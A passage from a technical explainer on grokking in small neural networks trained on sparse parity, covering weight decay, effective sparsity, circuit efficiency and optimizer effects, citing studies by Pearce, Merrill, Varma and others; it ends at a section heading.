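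Theory gives some support for treating the empty columns as the stable part of the solution. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study networks without biases that raise each neuron's weighted sum to the power k instead of applying ReLU. The margin is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over the wrong one on any string in the dataset. They prove that in every network with the largest possible margin for a fixed overall weight size, each active neuron has zero weight on every distractor bit and weights of equal size on the k relevant bits. The theorem requires a width of at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, or four for three-bit parity, but it does not determine how many neurons the network uses.

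They also trained such a network on ten-bit strings with four relevant bits, and its weights approached the predicted form. The proof does not cover ReLU, and for three-bit parity it measures weight size by summing the fourth powers of the neurons' lengths instead of using ordinary L2. Still, finding the largest margin at a fixed weight size is closely related to finding the smallest weights that give every output a size of at least 1, which is the problem behind the cost table.

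*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) conjectures that networks grok sparse parity because a very sparse network can solve the task, and cites the constructions of Merrill and colleagues as evidence that such a network exists. How to read this conjecture depends on whether "sparse" refers to rows (few neurons) or columns (few connected inputs). If it means few neurons, L2 weight decay gives little reason to expect such a network, since solutions with 4, 6, 8 and 12 neurons can all have the same L2 penalty. If it means few connected inputs, every solution described above is sparse.

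## How do the weights change between memorising and generalising?

Two groups of researchers tracked the weights of small networks trained on sparse parity as the networks went from memorising to generalising. Pearce and colleagues found that the input connections from the distractor bits weakened. Merrill and colleagues looked at whole neurons and found that nearly all of them shrank while six or eight grew. In both experiments, test performance changed much more abruptly than most of the weights did.

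### The connections from distractor bits fade

Pearce and colleagues trained their one-layer network on a fixed set of 1,200 thirty-digit strings, in which only the first three digits were relevant. They used a cross-entropy loss with an L1 penalty on the weights.

Training accuracy rose first, while test accuracy stayed near chance. In this phase, the network had large positive and negative weights on distractor digits as well as relevant ones, so its predictions depended on both. Later, the weights from the 27 distractor digits fell close to zero and the network relied on the first three digits, as a correct solution must. By then its test accuracy was perfect.

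The training loss also rose slightly before the network generalised. Pearce and colleagues chart only the cross-entropy, but training lowers the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty. For example, if the cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the predictions on the training strings become a little less confident, but the sum falls from 0.31 to 0.22.

The rise in cross-entropy suggests that the weight decay penalty was moving the weights in a direction that increased it, because full-batch gradient descent on the cross-entropy alone, with small enough steps, would never raise it. This evidence is not conclusive, since overly large steps can also raise the cross-entropy.

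Pearce and colleagues followed individual weights and found that most of them moved smoothly from their memorising values to their generalising values. The network appears to switch suddenly between the two solutions because the test loss fell sharply when the last connections from the distractor digits disappeared.

This account of the weights comes from one run. Pearce and colleagues also trained over a thousand networks on the task with other settings, but they used those to find out when networks memorise or generalise, not to trace individual weights.

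### A few neurons grow while the rest decay

Merrill and colleagues trained their 1,000-neuron network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, with the hinge loss and a weight decay of 0.01. They repeated the run with five random seeds, each giving a new training set and new starting weights, and tested all five networks on the same 100 strings.

To find out how many neurons the network was using, they pruned it. The test has four steps:

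1. Rank the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights, that is, by the length of their rows in W.
2. Keep only the largest neuron, delete the rest and record the prediction for every string in a chosen set.
3. Add the next largest neuron and record the predictions again, and so on down the ranking.
4. Stop when the pruned network gives the same prediction as the full network on every string.

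The neurons left at that point are the active subnetwork, and their number is the effective sparsity. Suppose a network has five neurons with row lengths 5, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If the two neurons with the longest rows reproduce all but one of the full network's predictions, and the top three reproduce all of them, the effective sparsity is 3.

The effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude as the test loss dropped and the network began to generalise. At the end of training, the active subnetworks of the five runs had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons, each less than 1% of the hidden layer. Leon reports a similar size, about seven active neurons, for his best networks on the same 40-bit task. His experiment is not an exact replication, because he added mechanisms that regulate how often each neuron fires and which connections it uses.

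Merrill and colleagues point out that the fall in effective sparsity can be detected from the training data alone. Once the network has fitted the training set, its predictions on those strings match the labels, so the pruning test finds the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that predicts every training label correctly on its own. This takes many neurons in a large memorising network but only a few in a generalising one.

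Merrill and colleagues traced the neurons of the final subnetwork back through training. They compared the average size of three groups: the neurons that ended up in the subnetwork, all the other neurons, and a random group as large as the subnetwork. The three averages were similar for most of the plateau. Slightly before test accuracy rose, the subnetwork's neurons began to grow rapidly, while the others slowly decayed.

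Individual neurons follow the same pattern. Merrill and colleagues found that the neurons that were dominant when training accuracy first passed 98% grew slightly before the transition and then shrank away. The neurons of the final subnetwork were largely inactive during memorisation and grew very large later. By the end, most of the 1,000 neurons had shrunk to almost nothing.

A neuron's row can grow while its output weight shrinks, so size does not directly show what the neuron contributes. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran the small subnetwork by itself at each stage of training and measured how often it agreed with the full network on the test strings. The subnetwork came to match the full network's predictions at the transition. After the transition, the other neurons, run without the subnetwork, agreed with the full network less often. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition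 between a dense subnetwork that controls the predictions early in training and a sparse one that takes over.

Weight growth makes the network sparser because the prediction is the sign of a sum, and a few large terms can decide the sign. If six neurons together contribute +3 or −3 and the other 994 together never contribute more than 1 in either direction, deleting the 994 changes no prediction. The network is then sparse by the pruning test, even though most of its weights are not yet zero.

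The growth in the final subnetwork must come from the gradient of the loss, because weight decay only shrinks weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, the standard update rule shrinks a weight with no gradient by 0.1% per step, which halves it in about 690 steps, or 22 passes through the training set. Decay acts on every neuron, including those in the final subnetwork, so the gradient must enlarge their weights faster than decay shrinks them.

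Merrill and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weight decay of 0.001, and again with four relevant bits instead of three. Both repeats showed the same sparsification and selective growth. The pattern appeared at the lower decay even though a weight with no gradient takes ten times as long to halve, so it does not depend on one particular strength of decay. Both strengths are above zero, so comparing them does not show what would happen without weight decay.

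### How the two findings fit together

The two experiments differ in almost every setting, as well as in what they measured.

| | Pearce and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 30 | 40 |
| Relevant bits | 3 | 3, repeated with 4 |
| Training strings | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge |
| Penalty | L1 | L2 norm |
| Runs with traced weights | 1 | 5 in the main setting |
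| What vanishes | Input connections (columns of W) | Neurons (rows of W) |
| What grows | Not the focus | 6 or 8 neurons |

Removing rows also removes most of the spurious connections. If only six neurons survive in the 40-bit network, they retain at most 6 × 37 = 222 of its 37,000 spurious connections, or 0.6%. Losing the other neurons would therefore be enough to leave the distractor columns almost empty.

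But the remaining 222 connections can still cause wrong predictions. Suppose a surviving neuron has weights of size 1 on the three relevant bits and 0.3 on each of the 37 distractors. Flipping one relevant bit changes the neuron's weighted sum by 2. The distractors add random noise to this sum, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √37, or about 1.8, which is often enough to mask or mimic a change in a relevant bit. To generalise reliably, the network must also shrink the distractor weights within the surviving rows, at least relative to the relevant ones.

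Merrill and colleagues measured the length of whole rows, so their plots do not separate a surviving neuron's useful weights from its spurious ones, but Pearce and colleagues' chart does. The two experiments suggest that a network loses most spurious connections along with the neurons they lead to, and the rest as the surviving neurons stop responding to distractors. Confirming this would require taking both measurements in the same run.

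Generalisation can lag behind memorisation even without competition between neurons. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced this delay in a linear model, which has no hidden neurons. They trained it on two points, each with one useful input and three spurious ones: the square, the cube and a rapidly oscillating sine of the useful input. The weights started at 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each spurious one. Accuracy on new data was much lower than training accuracy between about epochs 20 and 1,000, but nearly matched it by about epoch 2,000.

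With no rows to remove, the model could only improve by changing the balance between its four input weights. The example is artificial because Miller and colleagues had to choose unusual starting weights to get a clear delay. It shows that changing the columns can be enough to produce grokking, but not that it is enough on parity, where the network also has to form neurons that combine three bits.

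The output weights change as well. *Two Speeds of Learning* tracked them separately on several tasks, including 40-bit parity, with three seeds. Before the networks generalised, the updates to the output weights favoured the training examples over new ones, and this bias faded as test accuracy rose. Neither a count of active neurons nor a chart of the input columns would show this change.

### Why accuracy jumps when the weights move smoothly

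Accuracy depends only on whether each output is on the correct side of zero. A weight can therefore change for a long time without affecting accuracy, until one more small step flips an output's sign and changes the accuracy.

Suppose that in the 40-bit task, the network's output on a new string is the sum of two parts. The relevant bits contribute a signal of size s towards the correct answer, and each of the 37 distractor bits pushes the output by r, either towards the correct answer or away from it. This is a simplification, because a real network gives the distractors unequal weights and combines them inside its neurons.

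Consider a string on which 22 distractors push towards the wrong answer and 15 towards the right one. The net push is 7r in the wrong direction. With a signal of 1, the output on the correct side is

1 − 7r

Reducing r from 0.15 to 0.14 raises this value from −0.05 to +0.02, which changes the prediction from wrong to right. Nothing special happens to the weights in this step, and the same reduction from 0.25 to 0.24 would leave the prediction wrong.

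Predictions for other strings change at other values of r. If the net push against the correct answer is r, the prediction becomes right when r falls below 1. If the net push is 13r, the prediction becomes right when r falls below 1/13. On half of all strings, the distractors happen to push towards the correct answer, so those predictions are right throughout. The distractors never cancel out completely because there are 37 of them, an odd number. As long as r is larger than the signal, the distractors therefore determine every prediction, and accuracy is exactly 50%.

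The table follows r as it halves repeatedly from 10, with a signal that starts at 1.

| Times r has halved | r | Accuracy if the signal stays at 1 | Accuracy if the signal doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 74% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 84% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 98% | 100% |
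| 8 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of s to r, so doubling the signal helps exactly as much as halving the noise. If the signal stays at 1, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% over five halvings of the noise. If the signal also doubles with each halving, accuracy starts to rise earlier and the rise takes only three halvings. The growth of the right neurons in Merrill and colleagues' networks can therefore matter as much as the decay of the others.

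Under L2 decay alone, each halving in the table takes the same time, whereas L1 reduces r at a constant rate. If L1 reduces r from 10 to zero while the signal stays at 1, accuracy stays at 50% for the first nine tenths of the time and rises only in the last tenth. This matches Pearce and colleagues' observation, in a run with an L1 penalty, that the network generalised as the last spurious weights disappeared.

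### What the threshold leaves unexplained

The threshold explains a jump in accuracy but not a sharp drop in the test loss. Cross-entropy depends on how wrong an output is, so it can fall while the prediction stays wrong. In the table, with a steady signal, the average cross-entropy on new strings falls from about 24 to 2.7 during the first three halvings of the noise, while accuracy does not change. If shrinking noise were the only cause, the test loss would decline long before accuracy rose.

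The test loss dropped sharply in Pearce and colleagues' runs and changed abruptly in Merrill and colleagues' runs, so some part of the network's computation probably changed quickly. This is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' statement that *most* of the weights moved smoothly, since six or eight neurons out of a thousand could still have grown rapidly. Such growth has a magnified effect on the output because a neuron's contribution is the product of its incoming and output weights, so doubling both makes the contribution four times as large.

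It is possible to see a sudden rise in accuracy without any sudden change in the weights or the loss. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, proved this for a linear model that learns to copy the outputs of another linear model. They count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. With many normally distributed inputs, accuracy is then a fixed function of the loss L:

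accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. When the loss is 100 times the threshold, accuracy is 8%. When the two are equal it is 68%, and when the loss is a quarter of the threshold it is 95%. Both the training loss and the test loss fall smoothly, but the test loss falls later, so test accuracy rises later as well. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in their model is an artefact of how they measure accuracy and does not mark a change from memorising to understanding.

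Their conclusion applies only partly to parity, because the linear model has no hidden neurons and does not have to learn a combination of inputs. In the parity networks, a different set of neurons controls the predictions after the transition, so the way the network computes its answer has changed. The threshold can't produce this change, though it can make it look more sudden than it is.

Effective sparsity can also exaggerate how suddenly the network changes, because it is a count that depends on how neurons rank by size. Suppose a network needs six particular neurons to get every training label right. If five of them are the largest in the network and the sixth ranks 300th, the pruning test has to keep 300 neurons to include it. The average neuron sizes in Merrill and colleagues' groups were close together for most of the plateau. If individual neurons are similarly close, modest growth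 could lift the sixth neuron past hundreds of others and cut the count from 300 to 6. Part of the steep fall in effective sparsity may therefore reflect gradual growth.

How sharp the jump is also depends on the number of distractors. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, trained small networks to predict parity and varied the number of random bits they added to each input. To each accuracy curve they fitted the function

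accuracy = ¾ + ¼ · erf(c(t − t*))

which rises from 50% to 100%. Here t is the training time, t* is the midpoint of the rise and c measures how steep it is. Fitting the same form to training accuracy let them compare the two rises. Runs with more random bits had a longer delay relative to the time they took to fit the training data, and test accuracy then rose less steeply.

They suggest that two influences shape the rise: the network's improving fit to the data and a slower pressure towards a simpler solution. With few random bits, the network is still improving its fit as it generalises, which happens fast. With many, it generalises later and depends mainly on the slower pressure. The two accuracy columns in the table show a similar difference, with accuracy rising more steeply when the signal grows than when only the noise shrinks. They offer this account as a possible explanation and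 call for experiments to check it.

### Does the growth of a few neurons cause the jump?

Merrill and colleagues say the takeover by the sparse subnetwork is "likely a causal effect of norm growth". They did not test this by intervening on the neurons. A direct test would hold the growing neurons at a fixed size during training and check whether the jump disappears, or enlarge them early and check whether the jump comes sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes a later intervention on parity that fixes the overall size of the weights, not the size of particular neurons.

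The method of choosing the neurons also guarantees part of the result. The pruning test keeps neurons in order of size, so the final subnetwork consists of the largest neurons at the end of training. Earlier in training, their average size was similar to that of the others, so they were bound to become larger than the others at some point. The random comparison group does not remove this bias, because it was not selected for being large. The informative findings are that so few neurons are enough, that they did not stand out for most of the plateau, and that they started growing just before test accuracy rose.

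That timing is hard to determine, because random variation on only 100 test strings can hide a small early rise in accuracy. Averaging five runs reduces this variation, but test accuracy may still have started to rise before the rise was visible in the plots. A perfect test score also doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on all strings, since a network that is wrong on 3% of them still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100.

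Five seeds are enough to show that the pattern recurs, but too few to show how often networks on this task follow it. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* gives some idea of the variation for a different network, which had four hidden layers and trained on 550 strings of 50 bits, three of them relevant. Only 24 of 508 runs met the criteria for a long plateau followed by one clean jump. Test accuracy had to take at least 5,000 epochs to reach 60% after the network fitted the training data, go from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs without falling back during its rise, and finish at 95% or higher. The other 484 runs did not all improve gradually, because a run could miss the criteria for other reasons, such as never generalising. When accuracy rises in several stages, the weights may change in ways that neither Pearce and colleagues nor Merrill and colleagues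 observed.

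## Why does weight decay shrink the connections to distractor bits and spare the others?

L2 weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, whether it connects to a relevant bit or a distractor. The distractor connections fade because the gradient of the loss keeps restoring only the connections to relevant bits.

### Two forces on one weight

Let w be the weight from input bit i to a hidden neuron, and let u be that neuron's output weight. With the hinge loss, a training example affects w only if its y·f(x) is below 1 and the neuron is active on it. One training step then changes the weight as follows:

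w ← w − ηλw + ηu · avg(y·xᵢ)

The middle term is the change from weight decay, and the last term is the change from the loss. Here avg(y·xᵢ) is the average of y·xᵢ over the batch, with examples that do not affect w counted as zero. Merrill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, so decay removes 0.1% of the weight at each step.

The weight stops changing when the two terms cancel:

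λw = u · avg(y·xᵢ)

If w and u are both 0.5, the left side is 0.005, and an average of 0.01 balances it. Ten training strings out of 1,000 are therefore enough to hold the weight at 0.5 if they all push it in the same direction. Decay this weak can remove a weight only if the pushes from the loss stop or cancel out.

The updates from the hinge loss stop once every training example has y·f(x) above 1. Merrill and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of active neurons directly to weight decay, which takes effect once the training loss is almost zero.

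However, decay acts alone only briefly. It shrinks the incoming weights, biases and output weights together, so the network's output falls by about 0.2% per step. An example with y·f(x) = 1.1 drops below 1 after about 48 steps, and one with y·f(x) = 2 after about 350. The example then contributes to the gradient again. With cross-entropy, which Pearce and colleagues used, an example's contribution shrinks as y·f(x) grows but never reaches zero. It is 12% of full strength at y·f(x) = 2 and 0.7% at y·f(x) = 5.

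### Why the loss restores the relevant weights

A neuron in the eight-neuron parity network is active only when the relevant bits match one particular pattern. All the strings that activate it have the same relevant bits and the same label, so for each relevant bit, y·xᵢ has the same sign on all of them. Each of these strings with y·f(x) below 1 pushes the neuron's weights on the relevant bits away from zero.

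A distractor bit is +1 on about half of those strings and −1 on the rest, so the pushes on its weight mostly cancel. If 16 examples are below 1, a relevant weight receives 16 pushes in the same direction, while a distractor weight receives a net push of about 4 in a random direction. With 100 examples, the net pushes are 100 and about 10.

The cancellation is less complete if the network is using the distractor weight to memorise. When decay shrinks such a weight, the examples that depend on it are among the first to fall below a margin of 1, and their gradients push the weight back up. Decay alone would therefore leave a memorising network at a point where decay and the loss balance. It can move away from that point only if other weights can fit the same examples with a smaller weight decay penalty.

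A small model illustrates how the parity neurons take over from spurious connections. Suppose there are N training examples. A shared weight s, which stands for the parity neurons, adds s to y·f(x) for every example. Each example also has a private weight r, which stands for spurious connections and adds r to y·f(x) for that example only. Fitting an example requires s + r = 1. This is a simplification, since a real spurious connection helps some examples and hurts others.

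Each example pushes equally hard on the shared weight and on its own private weight. The shared weight therefore receives N times as much support as a private one, and decay balances this support when

s = N·r

Combined with s + r = 1, this gives s = N/(N + 1) and r = 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 examples, s is 0.999 and each private weight is 0.001. With a single example, both are 0.5, because the shared weight helps only one example, just as the private weight does.

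Suppose the network starts by memorising, with s = 0 and every r = 1. At each step, decay lowers each private weight by 0.1%, so the output for every example falls slightly short of its target. The gradient from each example then raises both its own private weight and the shared weight. Because the shared weight receives the gradients from all N examples, it makes up nearly the whole shortfall, and the private weights shrink almost as fast as they would under decay alone. The shared weight accounts for half of the fit after about 690 steps and 99% of it after about 4,600.

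The shared weight grows during this process even though weight decay acts on it too. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, a few neurons likewise grew while the rest decayed. As the parity neurons grow, they raise the margins of more training examples above 1, which removes the gradient that sustained more of the spurious connections.

Decay also favours removing spurious connections within the neurons that survive. In the eight-neuron network, the vector of each neuron's incoming weights and bias has norm 2. Adding 37 distractor weights of 0.3 increases the norm to about 2.7, which raises the neuron's L2 penalty, after balancing, by 35%. The distractor weights contribute only noise on new strings.

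### Decay times under L1 and L2

The following table shows how a weight that starts at 0.5 shrinks when the loss gradient does not counteract weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01.

| Steps | Weight under L2 | Weight under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.389 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.303 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 4,600 | 0.005 | 0 |

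L2 multiplies the weight by 0.999 at each step, so the weight takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of its original size and never reaches zero. That is about 147 passes through Merrill and colleagues' training set. L1 subtracts 0.001 at each step and finishes in 500. (In practice, plain L1 steps leave the weight hovering within 0.001 of zero.)

These times assume the usual squared L2 penalty. With the unsquared penalty printed in Merrill and colleagues' paper, the penalty's gradient for each weight is divided by the norm of the full parameter vector. If that norm is 10, the same decline takes ten times as long.

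L1 and L2 also differ when the loss weakly pushes a weight away from zero. Suppose the loss pushes a distractor weight upwards with an average strength of 0.005. Under L2, the pull towards zero is 0.01 times the weight, so the weight settles at 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. Under L1, the pull stays at 0.01 however small the weight gets, so the weight goes to zero. In the small model, L1 likewise removes the private weights, whereas L2 leaves each of them at 1/(N + 1).

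### Why L2 leaves redundant neurons

Merging pattern neurons in the three-bit network showed one reason for the redundant neurons that Pearce and colleagues saw under L2. Duplicating a neuron shows a more general reason. If we replace any hidden neuron with two copies and divide each copy's incoming weights, bias and output weight by √2, each copy contributes half as much as the original, so the network computes the same function.

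Duplication doubles the number of weights and divides each one by √2. Each squared weight is therefore half its original size, so the L2 penalty doesn't change. The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute weights, rises by a factor of 2/√2, or about 1.41.

The forces on the weights lead to the same conclusion. If one copy is half the size of the other, the loss pushes its incoming weights half as hard, because the push is proportional to its output weight. L2 decay also pulls half as hard, so both copies grow or shrink by the same percentage and the smaller one survives. L1 pulls equally hard on both, but the loss pushes the smaller copy less, so it shrinks. As it shrinks, the loss pushes it even less, until it disappears.

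This makes it harder to explain why Merrill and colleagues' networks, which were trained with L2, ended up with only six to eight active neurons. The best four-, six- and eight-neuron solutions found so far all have the same penalty, which is consistent with the number of active neurons varying between seeds. But duplicating neurons could extend any of these solutions to hundreds of neurons without increasing the penalty, and the trained networks did not end up with that many.

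The pruning test may account for a little of this. A copy of a neuron with incoming and output weights one tenth as large contributes only one hundredth as much as the original. Fifty such copies could supply a third of the combined output, and the test would still leave them out if the original alone gave the right sign. But Merrill and colleagues found that most neurons shrank to almost nothing, so copies that the test misses are unlikely to be the main explanation.

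Unequal growth is a more plausible explanation. The gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its output weight, and vice versa, so a useful neuron grows roughly exponentially at first. If one neuron grows by 1% per step and another by 0.8%, the ratio of the first to the second increases about 53-fold in 2,000 steps. The fastest-growing neurons can fit the training data before the others become large, after which the gradient no longer sustains the others and they decay. On this explanation, the gradient determines which few neurons grow large, and L2 decay shrinks the rest. Merrill and colleagues observed late, rapid growth, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

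### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, develop the comparison of weight-decay penalties into a general theory. They use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. They propose that grokking occurs when a network can hold both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn.

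They tested this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made answer tables. Both were right on the training examples, but on the test examples the generalising table was right and the memorising table was confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table, which was the product of two numbers. To make the generalising table's strength grow more slowly, they started one of its two numbers at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorising table. They also set the weight penalty for the memorising table to twice that for the generalising one.

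The simulation produced grokking. The generalising table began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When the generalising table instead had twice the penalty of the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally quickly from the start, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

The theory also explains why the generalising circuit should need a smaller weight norm. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new training example, while a generalising one already gives the right answer. The memorising circuit's weight norm should therefore rise with the size of the training set until it exceeds the generalising circuit's, at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Likewise, in the small model, fitting N examples with private weights alone gives a sum of squares of N, while the shared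 weight can fit them with a sum of squares of 1.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels so that those networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce outputs of a given size, while networks that had generalised did not.

They then took networks that had generalised and continued training them on a small subset of the data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to near zero, a reversal they named "ungrokking". This threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. They saw similar drops on other tasks with modular arithmetic and permutations.

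The critical size was less definite in practice than in theory. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalised fell to the same accuracy only when the subset had 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training also matter, because they affect which circuits a network finds.

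In a randomly chosen run from Varma and colleagues' experiments, the outputs of both circuits on the training data rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the overall size of the weights fell. They suggest that the network may have been removing irrelevant parameters, but their method for separating the two circuits is imperfect, and they did not identify which weights disappeared.

Varma and colleagues did not test their theory on sparse parity. For three-bit parity, an easy calculation shows that squared weights summing to 16 are enough to generalise, however many training strings there are. Applying the theory with confidence would also require knowing the sum of squared weights needed to memorise 1,000 strings. They regard the theory's dependence on weight decay as its biggest limitation, because grokking can also occur without it.

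### Fast fitting and slow shrinking

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that weak decay can produce two separate phases of training. They study a continuous version of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

w stands for all the weights and F for the training loss. The theorem describes what happens as λ approaches zero. At first the weights follow almost the same path as without decay, until they reach a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a network with more weights than it needs, such points usually form a continuous surface.

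After a time of about 1/λ, the weights begin to drift noticeably along this surface. With a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, that time is 1,000 training steps. Decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, and the gradient of the loss cancels the part of this pull that would move them off the surface and raise the loss. The rest of the pull points along the surface, so the weights shrink while the network continues to fit the data.

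In the small model, the surface contains every set of weights with s + r = 1 for each example, and the drift is the gradual shift from the private weights to the shared one. Leon describes a related proof by other researchers for linear regression with an L2 penalty. In that setting, gradient descent quickly sets the part of the weights that affects the training predictions, and decay slowly removes a part that affects only new predictions.

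Boursier and colleagues also show that the initial weights matter. In linear regression, weights that start at zero reach the smallest solution in the fast phase, leaving no smaller one for weight decay to reach. The small model behaves the same way. If all its weights start at zero, the shared weight grows N times as fast as any private one and the network never memorises. The balance of forces therefore explains which solution the network ends up with, but not why it memorises first. One likely reason it does so on parity is that it has no built-in shared weight.

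In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. Three patterns could generate the whole table, but the model could use ten. The training loss was near zero by time 1, with all ten patterns in use. Seven of them began to fade from about time 100, and the model had recovered the correct table by about time 10,000. The weight decay λ was 0.001, so most of the improvement came after time 1/λ, which is 1,000. The seven extra patterns are similar in role to the spurious connections on parity.

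They saw the same sequence in a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, which fitted ten points on a curve almost immediately and found a simpler curve much later. Their proof doesn't cover that network, because it requires a smooth loss and ReLU has a kink. It also excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, since without decay the weights would grow forever. Neither of the main parity experiments meets the theorem's conditions.

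The theorem shows that the weights shrink during the slow phase, but it doesn't cover test accuracy. Shrinking the weights improves generalisation only if the smaller weights compute a better rule. On parity, this depends on whether generalising needs smaller weights than memorising.

### Slow learning without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob analyse a model in which irrelevant weights shrink even without decay. Its output is

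f(x) = u·v·x₁ + w·z

where x₁ is a faint core feature equal to ε times the correct label, and z is a list of d random nuisance features. The model is called bilinear because the weight on the core feature is a product of two trainable numbers, u and v. Let θ = εuv, so that at θ = 1 the core feature fits every label on its own. With a squared loss, an L2 penalty and u = v at the start, training follows two equations:

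dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − θ − a·w)θ − 2λθ

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Bw − λw

The list a holds each nuisance feature's chance correlation with the training labels. The table B holds the average product of each pair of nuisance features over the training set.

In the equation for w, chance correlations push the nuisance weights up in proportion to 1 − θ, the share of the label that the core feature has not yet fitted. This push disappears as θ approaches 1. The term −Bw, which also comes from the loss, then pulls the nuisance weights back towards zero, even if λ is zero.

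In the equation for θ, growth is proportional to both ε and θ, so a faint feature with a small initial weight takes a long time to learn. When there are fewer nuisance features than training examples, n, the basic time scale is

ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, ℓ is 500. Without decay, the paper's formula gives a time to 95% test accuracy of about 1,900 if θ starts at 0.1, and about 3,100 if it starts at 0.01. The nuisance weights do not take longer to adjust as the core feature becomes fainter.

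The remaining training loss drives this slow phase. The 360 nuisance features can't fit 400 labels exactly, so about a tenth of the original squared loss remains. Training accuracy can still reach about 99.9%, because it depends only on the sign of each output. The network therefore appears to have finished fitting the data even though the loss continues to push θ upwards.

Weight decay lengthens the wait in this example. A decay of 0.0001 raises it from about 1,900 to 2,500, and with a decay of 0.001 the model never reaches 95%. A faint feature needs large weights. At θ = 1, u and v are both 10, so their squares sum to 200, while the squares of the nuisance weights that fit the data best on their own sum to only about 9. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the generalising circuit is the less efficient one.

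Unlike this example, the parity networks have relevant bits that are as strong as the distractors, and enough weights to memorise the whole training set. The corresponding case in the bilinear model is when there are more nuisance features than training examples. The nuisance weights can then fit every label, leaving no loss to drive learning of the core feature. Gning and Dohmatob find that test accuracy stays at 50% in this case when the core feature is faint.

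Their formula for the end point of training also shows when weak decay can rescue the model. Let b be the smallest set of nuisance weights that fits every training label. Decay shifts some of the fitting to the core feature only if

‖b‖² > 1/ε

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squares of those weights. With 400 examples and 800 nuisance features, ‖b‖² is about 1, so decay helps only if ε is above about 1. If the core feature is that strong, the result agrees with the small model, in which decay favours the shared weight when memorising costs more.

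### Does the argument hold for Adam?

The balance between the gradient and weight decay depends on the gradient's size, which Adam's rescaling largely removes from the update. Two weights with steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001 both move by about η per step. In the small model, the shared weight would lose the advantage of receiving N pushes instead of one.

With AdamW, a weight stops changing when the decay term λw balances the rescaled gradient, whose size cannot stay much above 1. The weight therefore settles at a size of at most about 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024) prove a general version of this for full-batch training in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If AdamW converges under a suitable learning-rate schedule, its end point satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the original loss with every weight capped at 1/λ in size. With a decay of 0.01 the cap is 100, far above any weight that a small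 parity network needs. The conditions do not penalise a spurious weight below the cap, so a preference for a lower sum of squared weights cannot explain its removal from the final solution.

This objection does not apply to Merrill and colleagues' experiments, which used plain stochastic gradient descent. It is also weaker for the hinge loss in general. Once every example's margin is above 1, the gradient is exactly zero, so Adam's running average of the gradient soon fades and only weight decay changes the weights. With cross-entropy, a small gradient remains, and Adam can scale it up to a full-sized update.

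Training on random batches can restore part of the relevant weights' advantage. Suppose a distractor weight has a gradient of +1 on 55% of batches and −1 on the other 45%. The gradient averages 0.1 but has a typical size of 1, so Adam gives the weight a tenth of the push it would give a weight with a constant gradient. Adam therefore favours weights whose gradients point consistently in one direction, as they do for relevant bits. Full-batch training lacks this effect because every step uses the same examples.

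Varma and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that comparing L2 penalties can still be useful with Adam. They trained on modular addition using AdamW with full batches, and their predictions about dataset size and ungrokking held. But their theory treats weight decay as an L2 penalty in the loss, so it does not explain why the predictions also held with AdamW.

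## Is the generalising solution forming before test accuracy rises?

Weight decay treats all inputs alike, so only the gradient of the loss can distinguish the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues showed that even the first gradients can slightly favour the relevant bits, and that this advantage can build up for a long time while accuracy stays at chance.

### Why the first gradient favours the relevant bits

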